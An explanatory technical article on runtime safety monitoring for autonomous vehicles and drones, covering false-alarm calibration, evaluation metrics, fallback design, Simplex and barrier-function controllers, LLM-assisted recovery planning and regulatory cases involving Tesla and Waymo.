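where errₜ is 1 if the run caused a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a false alarm lowers the working target by 4.5 percentage points, which raises the threshold. A successful run without an alarm raises the working target by 0.5 points. A larger γ reacts faster to new conditions but makes the threshold jump about more.

Over T successful runs, the share of false alarms differs from α by at most

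(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

whatever happens to the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, so there are no false alarms and αₜ rises again. If it passes 1, every run causes an alarm and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since each false alarm above or below the target number moves αₜ by a fixed amount, that surplus or shortfall cannot keep growing. In the example, the bound is 19/T, which is 19 percentage points after 100 successful runs and 1.9 points after 1,000.

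*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

Jadhav and colleagues use a version that moves the threshold itself, and only after successful runs, because an alarm during a failed run is correct. If 40% of runs failed and the threshold also moved after failures, it would settle where 10% of all runs cause alarms, so the monitor could catch at most a quarter of the failures. In one set of simulated tasks, updating after every run gave a false-alarm rate of 0.5% but caught only 29% of failures. Updating only after successes raised the false-alarm rate to 8.2% but caught 94% of failures.

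This version kept the false-alarm rate between 8.2% and 8.9% across all the sets of simulated tasks, but the rate was 19% to 37% when the light and the objects changed together. Many runs failed in those conditions, which left few successes to learn from.

The method also requires knowing how each run would have ended without intervention. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor did not intervene, so every run continued after an alarm. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so false alarms cannot be counted. Moving a threshold does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot help once failing runs no longer score higher than successful ones.

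### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor detects 95% of those minutes. The table shows a million minutes of driving at two false-alarm rates.

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous minutes caught | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Alarms that are right | 1 in 106 | About 1 in 2 |

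At the 1% false alarm rate, a car has a false alarm every 100 minutes on average. A supervisor who sees one real hazard per 106 alarms may well stop taking them seriously. The same monitor would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of hazardous and normal minutes, where 99% of its alarms would be right.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is difficult to reach because conformal calibration would need at least 9,999 normal minutes, or about a week of continuous driving. Those minutes would have to come from many separate drives to resemble the ones in service. Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more hazards, unless engineers improve the score.

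AUROC hides this problem because it averages over all possible thresholds, and a vehicle can use only the few that rarely cause false alarms. Suppose monitor P scores 60% of hazards above every normal minute and scores the other 40% like normal minutes. Its AUROC is 80%. Monitor Q scores every hazard like a random pick from the top fifth of normal minutes, so its AUROC is 90%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, P catches 60% of hazards and Q catches 0.05%.

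Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when hazards are much rarer than normal inputs. This measure accounts for the share of alarms that are correct, but hazards must be about as rare in the test set as they are on the road.

### Measuring safety and availability

Counting correct alarms also leaves out what the vehicle does next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare outcomes with and without the monitor. Each outcome gets a safety score S and a mission score M, and the measures are averages over the test cases:

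- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

In an invented example, a car makes 1,000 test drives. S is 0 if the drive ends in a crash and 1 otherwise. M is 1 if the car completes the drive and 0 otherwise. An alarm makes the car stop safely, which ends the drive.

| | Crashes | Completed drives | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
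|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 | 980 | – | – | – |
| Monitor A | 8 | 950 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| Monitor B | 2 | 680 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.300 |
| Alarm on every drive | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.980 |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 0.020. Monitor B prevents six more crashes than A but needlessly ends 270 more drives, or 45 for each additional crash prevented. The measures quantify this tradeoff but don't determine which monitor is better.

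If S records only whether the monitor caught each perception error, and M records only whether it accepted each correct output, the measures reduce to familiar rates. Safety gain divided by the share of wrong outputs is the detection rate, residual hazard divided by the same share is the miss rate, and availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false-alarm rate.

Guerin and colleagues scored the same monitor by perception errors and by accidents. In the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if the detector's boxes changed implausibly between frames. The monitor caught about three quarters of the perception errors and prevented half of the accidents, but its availability cost was 0.065 when scored by errors and 0.80 when scored by accidents. The car stayed stopped after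 any alarm, so one false alarm early in a run lost all the remaining driving time. Only about eight of the 53 runs led to an accident without the monitor, so the 50% is a rough estimate, but the difference in availability is much larger and clearer.

The other example is a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A learned model proposes landing zones, and the monitor rejects those that appear to contain a road or a building. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged zone by zone, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would finally land. A false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability, because if the monitor wrongly rejects the one safe zone, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is.

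### Choosing test conditions

Ferreira and colleagues want the hazard analysis to determine the test conditions. To produce them, researchers usually add images of unknown classes, corrupt ordinary images with noise or blur, or change the weather and light in a simulator. A simulator also lets them replay a scenario with and without the monitor, which Guerin's measures require. But it contains only the dangers someone programmed into it, and its images differ from real ones.

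If engineers tune the threshold on the conditions they later test, the results will look too good. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured this effect with 24 combinations of image collection, classifier and monitor. They tested each combination on nine threats, including unknown classes, blur and adversarial images, and tuned the threshold in four ways:

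- on normal images only
- on normal images and the threat in the test
- on normal images and the eight other threats
- on normal images and all nine threats

Tuning the threshold on the same threat used in the test worked best, but an engineer cannot do this for an unforeseen danger. Adding the eight other threats gave a worse balance between caught errors and accepted correct outputs than using normal images alone, and made no significant difference to F1. These threats were so varied that they spread the scores widely and pushed the threshold too low or too high. Dang and colleagues suggest that threats closely related to the expected one might work better. SAFECAST's gains from altered scenes and instructions fit that suggestion, though its tests included some of the same kinds of change.

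The threshold also depends on which metric engineers optimise. When Dang and colleagues maximised F1, the resulting threshold rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. Maximising the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted avoids this, because that mean is zero if the monitor rejects everything.

A fair test therefore holds back whole conditions from the data used to set the threshold. If half the foggy images were used to set it, the other half no longer test the monitor on unforeseen fog. Jadhav and colleagues designed their monitor on one set of simulated tasks, fixed its settings and then ran each of five other sets once. They used a rule fixed in advance to choose how much to dim the light or move the camera, aiming for a failure rate near 40%. They also recoloured the walls, which barely affected the robot. Such harmless changes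 belong in a test because they show whether a monitor raises alarms merely because something looks new.

Testers must also decide beforehand what counts as a detection. In the surgical-robot tests, three people marked when each failure began, and the monitor had to show an alarm at or after that moment to count as detecting it. Any alarm during a successful run counted as false. The reported delay included computing time. A vehicle test must also apply the warning time set in the monitor's requirement.

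### How many test runs are enough

A monitor can pass a test with no misses, and this can still be weak evidence that its miss rate is low. Luo and colleagues give the example of a monitor that catches 30 dangerous situations out of 30. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would do this with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%. This is consistent with their guarantee from about 30 examples, which is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a claim about one finished monitor needs fresh test runs.

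To claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, testers need enough runs that a monitor with a 1% miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of catching every hazard:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299.

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazards takes about 300 hazardous runs without a miss. The number of runs required is roughly 3 divided by the claimed miss rate, so a claim of 0.1% requires about 3,000. One miss raises the requirement for 1% from 299 runs to 473, and two raise it to 628. Testers must choose the number of runs beforehand, because a team that keeps adding runs until the result looks good is more likely to pass a bad monitor.

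The runs must also be independent. Three hundred passes through the same puddle on one afternoon mostly repeat a single test. Engineers should vary the place, the light, the depth of the water and the speed in roughly the proportions they expect in service, because the 1% figure applies only to the mix of conditions tested.

The earlier flooded-road requirement allows the monitor to miss 1 in 100 encounters and to raise one false alarm per 20,000 kilometres. To support the false-alarm limit with 95% confidence, a fleet must drive about 60,000 kilometres without a false alarm, which 1,000 cars at 200 kilometres a day can do in under a day. But that would test the monitor only in that day's weather, so the fleet should spread the driving over the seasons. The miss rate is much harder to test on the road. If a planned path leads into deep water once in 100,000 kilometres, collecting 300 encounters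 takes about 30 million kilometres, or 150 days for the whole fleet, and each miss could put a car in the water. Engineers therefore have to stage most of the encounters on a test track or in a simulator, and show that the staged encounters resemble real floods.

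## Choosing a fallback and switching to it in time

A monitor prevents an accident only if the vehicle has a safe fallback and enough time to carry it out after the alarm. The choice of fallback depends on the type of vehicle and on what still works. A car with a failed camera cannot use a manoeuvre that relies on it, and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
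|---|---|---|
| Cautious version of the same plan | Perception that still works, if less well | The detector misses the hazard at any speed; fast traffic is close behind |
| Simpler verified controller | Working sensors, and a state it can recover from | The vehicle is already too close to the hazard |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and a rough view of the road ahead | Live traffic lanes, rail crossings, rising water |
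| Stop at the roadside | A free space and a way to check the path to it | There is no hard shoulder, or the fault affects the sensors that check the next lane |
| Return or landing | Enough battery, a known position and a clear site | The site has people, fire or vehicles on it |
| Handover to a driver | An alert person at the controls, with time to understand the scene | The hazard is seconds away |
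| Question to a remote operator | A data link, a free operator and a vehicle that can wait | The vehicle is still moving towards the hazard |

Slowing down is often the safety response that causes the least disruption. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the perception software more images of whatever lies ahead. But a car driving very slowly on a motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

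A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Whether a stop qualifies depends on where it happens, since a car stopped just past a blind bend may be hit from behind, while on a quiet street it would mostly cause inconvenience. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in lane, but it is harder because the car must find a gap and change lanes, perhaps using the same perception software that set off the alarm.

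A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. A quadcopter can hover, but it needs somewhere to land before its battery runs out. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small drones in which software independent of the autopilot assessed risk during the flight. The drone could then carry out a contingency plan automatically, or the pilot could do it.

Remote operators can interpret scenes that the software can't, but many cars share a few operators. Suppose a storm makes 50 cars request help at once, and five operators each need two minutes per car. The last cars wait 18 minutes for an operator, so every car must be able to wait safely.

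### A time budget for stopping

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, when its monitor raises an alarm about an obstacle. If the computers and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, the car covers 9 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another

v² / 2a = 17.9² / (2 × 3) = 53 metres,

so the car needs about 62 metres in total.

This budget leaves out the time the monitor takes to detect the problem. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated rain, the fastest setting without false alarms took 0.66 seconds on average, which would add 12 metres. The budget also assumes enough grip. On ice that allows braking at only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 169 metres.

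Handing control to a driver takes longer because the driver has to look up, work out what is happening and take hold of the controls. A driver who was reading will need more time than one who was watching the road. The handover times below are illustrative.

| Time before braking begins | Stopping distance at 20 mph | Stopping distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (automatic braking) | 18 m | 62 m |
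| 3 s (quick handover) | 40 m | 107 m |
| 5 s | 58 m | 143 m |
| 10 s (slow handover) | 103 m | 232 m |

If the car can see an obstacle only 100 metres ahead, even the quick handover comes too late at 40 mph. Handover suits limits that the car can predict, such as a motorway exit 2 kilometres away where its operational design domain ends. The car can also begin to slow while it waits for the driver. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared during a ten-second handover and at 3 afterwards, it stops in 139 metres instead of 232. The driver may never respond, so the car must still be able to stop by itself.

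### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At that rate, it would have hit the ground in less than nine more seconds.

The F-16 has an automatic ground collision avoidance system that keeps predicting where the aircraft would go if it rolled level and pulled up, and takes control when that path would only just clear the ground. NASA reports that the US Air Force fielded the system in the F-16 in 2014 and 2015 and in the F-35 in late 2019, and credits it with saving nine lives by the time of the report.

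The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general design in 2001 under the name Simplex. It has three parts:

- an unverified controller, which performs well but is too complex to prove safe
- a verified backup, which performs worse but is simple enough to check thoroughly
- a switch, also verified, that decides which of the two is in control

Runtime assurance is the broader name for such architectures. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) defines one for drones whose software was not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The unverified controller can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot or, in the F-16, a human pilot.

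The switch relies on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the system safe. No state in the set may break a safety limit, and once the backup takes over in the set, the system must stay inside it. Neither condition depends on the unverified neural network controller, so engineers can prove safety without knowing how that controller behaves.

For the car in the time budget, the backup is braking at 3 metres per second squared after 0.5 seconds. If d is the distance to a stationary obstacle and v is the speed, the recoverable set is

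d ≥ 0.5v + v² / 6.

The switch checks only at intervals, so it would act too late if it waited for the car to reach the edge of this set. A safe rule is to hand control to the backup if the unverified controller could take the system out of the set before the next check. Suppose the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. At 40 mph with an obstacle 65 metres ahead, the car is still recoverable, since it needs 62 metres. But if the controller accelerated, at the next check the obstacle would be 63.2 metres away and the car would need 63.5, so the switch must act now. If the obstacle were 70 metres ahead, the switch could wait until the next check.

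A weak backup makes the system intervene too often. If the backup could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car would need only 29 metres to stop from 40 mph, and the unverified controller could keep operating much longer. However, a proof that assumes this braking rate fails on a wet road where the tyres cannot achieve it. The conditions that cause errors in the learned component may also break the assumptions behind the backup. Like the safety forecasts described earlier, a switch that relies on the detector's output cannot react to an obstacle the detector has missed.

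### Computing the recoverable set

Reachability analysis finds the recoverable set by working backwards from the dangerous states. In a simple example, a car is driving towards a wall, and its distance from the wall is measured in cells. At each step, the car moves forward by a number of cells equal to its speed, and can then reduce its speed by 1. It crashes if its speed is greater than the number of cells left.

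In the first round, the analysis marks every state that leads to a crash in the next step. In the second, it marks every state from which even braking leads to a marked state. It repeats the second round until it finds no new states to mark.

| Speed | Lost after round 1 | Lost after round 2 | Lost after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 cell | Under 1 cell | Under 1 cell |
| 2 | Under 2 cells | Under 3 cells | Under 3 cells |
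| 3 | Under 3 cells | Under 5 cells | Under 6 cells |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the unmarked states are the recoverable set. At speed 3 the car needs six cells to stop, because it moves 3, then 2, then 1.

The general version, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in continuous time, also allows for disturbances such as wind. Let l(x) be the margin by which state x meets the safety limit, negative if it breaks the limit. The calculation starts with V₀(x) = l(x) and repeats

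Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ min_w Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }

where u is the control action, w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The controller picks the best action, the disturbance is then as harmful as possible, and the outer minimum records the worst margin along the way. States where V settles at zero or above are recoverable. The maximising action in each state also supplies a backup controller. If engineers have already chosen the backup, they replace the maximum with its action.

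The computation and memory required rise steeply with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, but a quadcopter with 12 variables needs 10²⁴, far more than any computer can store. Engineers therefore simplify the model, split it into smaller parts or, as in the F-16, predict only the backup's path from the current state.

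### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Simplex leaves the unverified controller alone until the last moment and then removes it. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states, and the system limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that engineers choose. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross the boundary. Whenever the unverified controller requests an action, a safety filter chooses the closest action that satisfies the inequality.

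For the car, ignoring the half-second delay, let h = d − v²/2a with a = 3. This is the distance that would remain after a full stop. The obstacle gets closer at speed v, and the speed changes at the acceleration u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/a.

Substituting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

Suppose γ is 0.5 per second and the learned controller asks to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared while travelling at 40 mph.

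| Distance to obstacle | h | Action after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 46.7 m | Accelerate at 0.9 m/s² |
| 80 m | 26.7 m | Brake at 0.8 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 0 m | Brake at 3 m/s² |

The filter barely changes the request at 100 metres and turns it into full braking at the boundary, so the car slows gradually instead of stopping suddenly. But finding a valid h can be as hard as computing the recoverable set, and if two limits conflict, there may be no allowed action. For example, a car might have to brake hard to avoid an obstacle ahead but keep going to avoid being hit by a truck close behind.

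Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, point out that both methods need a precise model of the environment and an explicit description of failure. An engineer can write down "do not hit the building" more easily than every reason not to land on its roof.

### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration by Collins Aerospace. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline, and a controller steered the aircraft based on that estimate. The system had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily, since a stationary aircraft can block others.

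Three conventional monitors estimated the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. The preferred one added up velocity readings from GPS. The second detected the painted line with traditional image processing and took over if GPS was missing or less accurate. If neither was available, the third added up acceleration readings, starting from the best recent estimate. Its errors accumulate, so it is useful only for a limited time.

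A selector used the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager gave one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The manager considered where the aircraft was and where it would end up if it stopped. The slow command shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate. The developers generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs that the components were correct.

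To create failures, the developers deliberately trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These were demonstration runs, and Cofer gives no failure rate, number of trials or count of needless stops. The runs show that the parts work together, but evidence of how reliably they do so would have to come from the proofs and further tests.

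A network that nobody has sabotaged can also fail in this way. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched in simulation for runway conditions that made an experimental Boeing system of the same type fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway.

The approach depends on a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer also questions whether engineers can always build them. They could here because GPS and a painted line give independent measurements of the same quantity. A pedestrian detector has no such simple substitute, since a laser reading cannot distinguish a person from a car.

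### Choosing an escape while a language model thinks

A delivery drone's landing pad may be covered in burning debris. The flight controller can still land the drone there, and its equations include no constraint against doing so. Large language models can often recognise such a danger from a description, but they may take seconds to answer.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which combines a fast anomaly detector, a slow language model and a planner that keeps several fallbacks available.

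The fast detector takes a text description of the objects in view, and a small language model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then scores how much this embedding differs from its nearest neighbours among embeddings from earlier safe flights. The threshold is set so that 95% of the safe observations score below it. On a computer small enough for a drone, describing the scene and computing the embedding took 0.053 seconds in total.

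An alarm starts the slow model, which either classifies the anomaly as harmless or selects one of several recovery regions for the drone to go to. Engineers define these regions in advance, for example an empty field or a place to hover.

The planner has to ensure that the regions are still within reach when the answer arrives. It plans one path to the original goal and one to each available recovery region, subject to two rules:

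1. All the paths must begin with the same action, so that carrying on for one more step never removes the last escape.
2. The recovery paths must be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time that the slow model may take.

After an alarm, the drone follows the part that all the recovery paths share, usually slowing down, so it has not yet passed the point where the paths divide when the model chooses a region. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length of the plan. The proof assumes that at least one recovery path exists at the start, that the model of the drone's motion is correct and that the answer arrives within K steps.

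In 500 simulated quadcopter flights, with plans lasting 4 seconds and up to 1.5 seconds for the language model to respond, AESOP always reached the region the model chose. A planner that kept escape routes open but did not allow for the model's response time succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape route only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. These rates do not measure whether the model chose a good region.

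Sinha and colleagues separately measured how good that judgement was, using written scenarios for an air taxi. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it answered immediately, the figures were 65% and 6%. Reasoning helped, but it took 18.9 seconds on average with GPT-4 in the timing tests. The smaller GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, still twice the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation. At 40 mph, a car covers 55 metres in 3.1 seconds and 338 metres in 18.9. Newer models will give different figures, but an engineer still has to set K from measured delays, including network delays, and choose a default for when no answer comes. Sinha and colleagues leave that default to future work.

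The fast detector involves a similar compromise. In simulated driving scenes with hazards such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, a language model with 7 billion parameters flagged 95% of the anomalies and 5% of the normal scenes, taking 0.32 seconds per description. The model used on the real drone took only 0.028 seconds but flagged 69% of the anomalies, also with 5% false alarms. Both models received correct lists of objects in this test, so the results exclude errors that a real object detector would make.

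The real drone's task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, AESOP diverted it to a blue box, and when both boxes were occupied, AESOP sent it to a holding zone. When a keyboard lay on the ground nearby, the fast detector raised an alarm, but the language model classified the keyboard as harmless and the drone landed as planned.

### Finding new places to go

AESOP's recovery regions can become dangerous, since a rooftop that was empty when the engineers chose it may later catch fire. FORTRESS, introduced by Ganai and colleagues, looks for destinations during the flight. Engineers supply only a general description of each strategy, such as "empty flat roofs". A vision-language model marks matching points in the camera image, and the system uses depth measurements to convert them into positions, which the drone stores in case it needs them.

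FORTRESS also prepares a list of possible dangers. A reasoning model suggests short phrases such as "near human" or "high temperature", and an embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers e. For a place described by the embedding z, the distance to a danger is

D = 1 − (z · e) / (‖z‖ ‖e‖),

which is smaller when the meanings are closer. FORTRESS sets a threshold for each danger so that most descriptions from past safe operation lie farther away than the threshold. It then treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer. This lets it distinguish a ladder from a person standing on a ladder without ever having recorded an accident.

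After an alarm, the planner searches for a path to a stored destination that stays away from these places and from physical obstacles. If it finds none, it tries another destination or strategy. Most of the slow work is already done by then, as Ganai and colleagues' measurements on a drone show:

| Step | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible destinations | Before an alarm | 5.8 s |
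| List possible dangers | Before an alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | Before an alarm | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check places for dangers | After an alarm | 0.01 s |
| Plan the path | After an alarm | 1.3 s |

A hovering drone can usually wait 1.3 seconds safely, but a car at 40 mph travels 23 metres in that time. Unlike AESOP, FORTRESS does not plan ahead for this delay, so a fast vehicle would need some other protection until the path is ready.

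In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found a safe path to a rooftop in more than 90% of cases and failed only when every roof had something unsafe on it. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two adapted methods. One, based on AESOP, avoided only physical collisions, so it planned paths close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. The other kept 4 metres away from every detected object, harmless or not, and often found no path.

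Accuracy in recognising danger depends on the embedding model. On invented scenes for a self-driving boat, the Voyage AI model had a balanced accuracy of 97% and Qwen2 had 72%. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, Voyage AI had 73% and Qwen2 had 90%. Asking the reasoning model o3-mini directly gave 83% on the boat scenes and 87% on the robot data, but each answer took about 3 seconds. An engineer would therefore have to test embedding models on data from the intended setting, including dangerous scenes.

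FORTRESS's planner is also limited because it draws a zone of fixed size around each danger and does not account for wind or slippery ground. A destination can become unsafe after the drone has stored it, so in the simulation FORTRESS kept checking for objects on the way and replanned if necessary. The real drone found its position with motion-capture sensors, which a delivery drone over a city would not have.

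### Returning to normal operation

A vehicle that never resumes its task after an alarm loses a lot of working time, as the car did in the simulated driving tests by Guerin and colleagues.

A rule for returning to normal operation should require evidence that the cause of the alarm has gone or was harmless. The taxiing aircraft used a separate monitor to check whether the camera images resembled the network's training data again, and could leave the slow or halt state once they did. AESOP resumes the task when the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. Normal operation should also resume only when the vehicle is well inside the recoverable set, so that the fallback does not have to take over from the unverified controller again at the next check.

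Using the same threshold for switching to the backup and back can make the system switch rapidly between controllers. In the Simplex example, the backup brakes until the car is just inside the recoverable set, the learned controller accelerates, and the backup takes over again a moment later. The repeated jerks can be dangerous in themselves, and each switch happens while the vehicle is still reacting to the previous one.

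Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, a method called hysteresis, and often with a minimum time in the fallback. For example, the backup might take over when the spare stopping distance could fall below zero by the next check, and hand back control only after that distance has stayed above 20 metres for 5 seconds. The rain-dependent speed limit discussed earlier has the same problem in a light drizzle, so a car could slow down at the first drops but speed up only after ten dry minutes.

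The waiting time reduces availability. If a monitor raises a false alarm after every 100 minutes of normal driving and the car then drives slowly for ten minutes, it spends about 9% of its time driving slowly unnecessarily. A shorter wait would reduce this but allow more switching. Some alarms should not clear automatically. After a suspected brake fault, or a third alarm within ten minutes, the car could stay stopped until a person has checked it.

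The learned controller also needs preparation before it takes over again. If it keeps a memory of recent observations, that memory may describe the situation before the fallback, so the controller should receive current observations for a few seconds while the backup still steers. Some designs also use this period to retrain the controller, as described in the section on changed physical conditions.

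A harmless object that stays in view can set off the same alarm repeatedly. In AESOP, the keyboard can trigger the fast detector again as soon as normal operation resumes, making the drone slow down and wait for the language model each time. Sinha and colleagues suggest the detector could learn from the model's verdict and ignore such objects the next time. If the verdict was wrong, the detector would keep ignoring a real danger, so an engineer might let the exemption expire at the end of the flight.

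## How monitors and fallbacks have worked on public roads

Most public evidence about monitors in everyday use comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It investigates suspected defects and publishes the recall reports that companies must file when they find one. For driving software, a recall usually means an update or a limit on where the cars may drive. In the cases below, the protection failed at different steps: detecting the danger, deciding how to respond, carrying out the fallback, or correcting the system afterwards.

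### Tesla's late and missing warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver is the fallback and must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a monitor, the degradation detection system, to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

In March 2026 NHTSA finished the first stage of an investigation into this monitor in about 2.4 million cars. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and gives glare and airborne dust or fog as typical conditions. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each,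 FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Detection failed, and the delay made the fallback useless. At 40 mph, even a quick handover to the driver takes more than 100 metres, as calculated in the previous section. The same glare may have caused both errors. If the monitor judges visibility from the camera images, it can fail at the same moment as the object detector that depends on them. Radar would have given an independent measurement.

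Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This claim is weak because affecting a crash could mean only giving an earlier warning, and by the same analysis the update would not have changed the other six. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

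The investigation is now an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed questions, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. At that point it still called the defect "alleged". Many of the questions ask for the quantities that earlier sections used to judge a monitor:

- the monitor's threshold, and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses
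- the time from when fog or glare comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to the alert
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all
- the miles driven each month with FSD on

NHTSA has asked about changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and the needless braking they cause. Raising a threshold to do this would also delay or suppress some correct alarms, though nobody outside Tesla knows whether this happened. NHTSA has also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a silent alert, even if the monitor raises it in time. The agency also wants all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone.

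The investigators suspect that some drivers did not know that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to act themselves. They quote public statements by Tesla, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and ask whether these match what the system can do. Drivers who believe such a statement will probably wait for a warning before taking over.

### Waymo's car in the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, as reported in AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

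The car detected the water but made the wrong decision. Slowing down helps when a car needs more time to look, but deep water is dangerous at any speed. Waymo says the defect appears on faster roads, where the car "may slow but not stop". It left the report's cause field blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the software underestimated the depth, gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic, or had no rule for this case.

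Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain for all 3,791 vehicles. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. A company can make such a change within hours because it doesn't alter the driving software. But the change depends on forecasts and on knowing which roads flood, and it doesn't improve how a car responds to water it still encounters. In the recall report, Waymo promised a final remedy later. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report.

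A month later, heavy rain hit Atlanta. One Waymo car stalled with water up to its headlights, and another drove a newspaper reporter through several flooded streets before stranding her, AccuWeather reports. Waymo then suspended service in six southern cities. The April limits were for faster roads, so they may not have applied to these streets. If so, the correction was too narrow, because it covered only the kind of road where the first accident happened.

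The same problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended the whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m. According to the mayor, at least five cars were by then stuck in flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car blocking traffic at a flooded junction and another disabled near a freeway. A passenger told reporters that remote staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move her car to the right-hand lane.

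These cars did not float away. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water, so the software may have stopped some of them deliberately. If so, the decision had improved since April and the fallback was now the weak point, because a car that stops in a flooded junction blocks the street and leaves its passenger in rising water.

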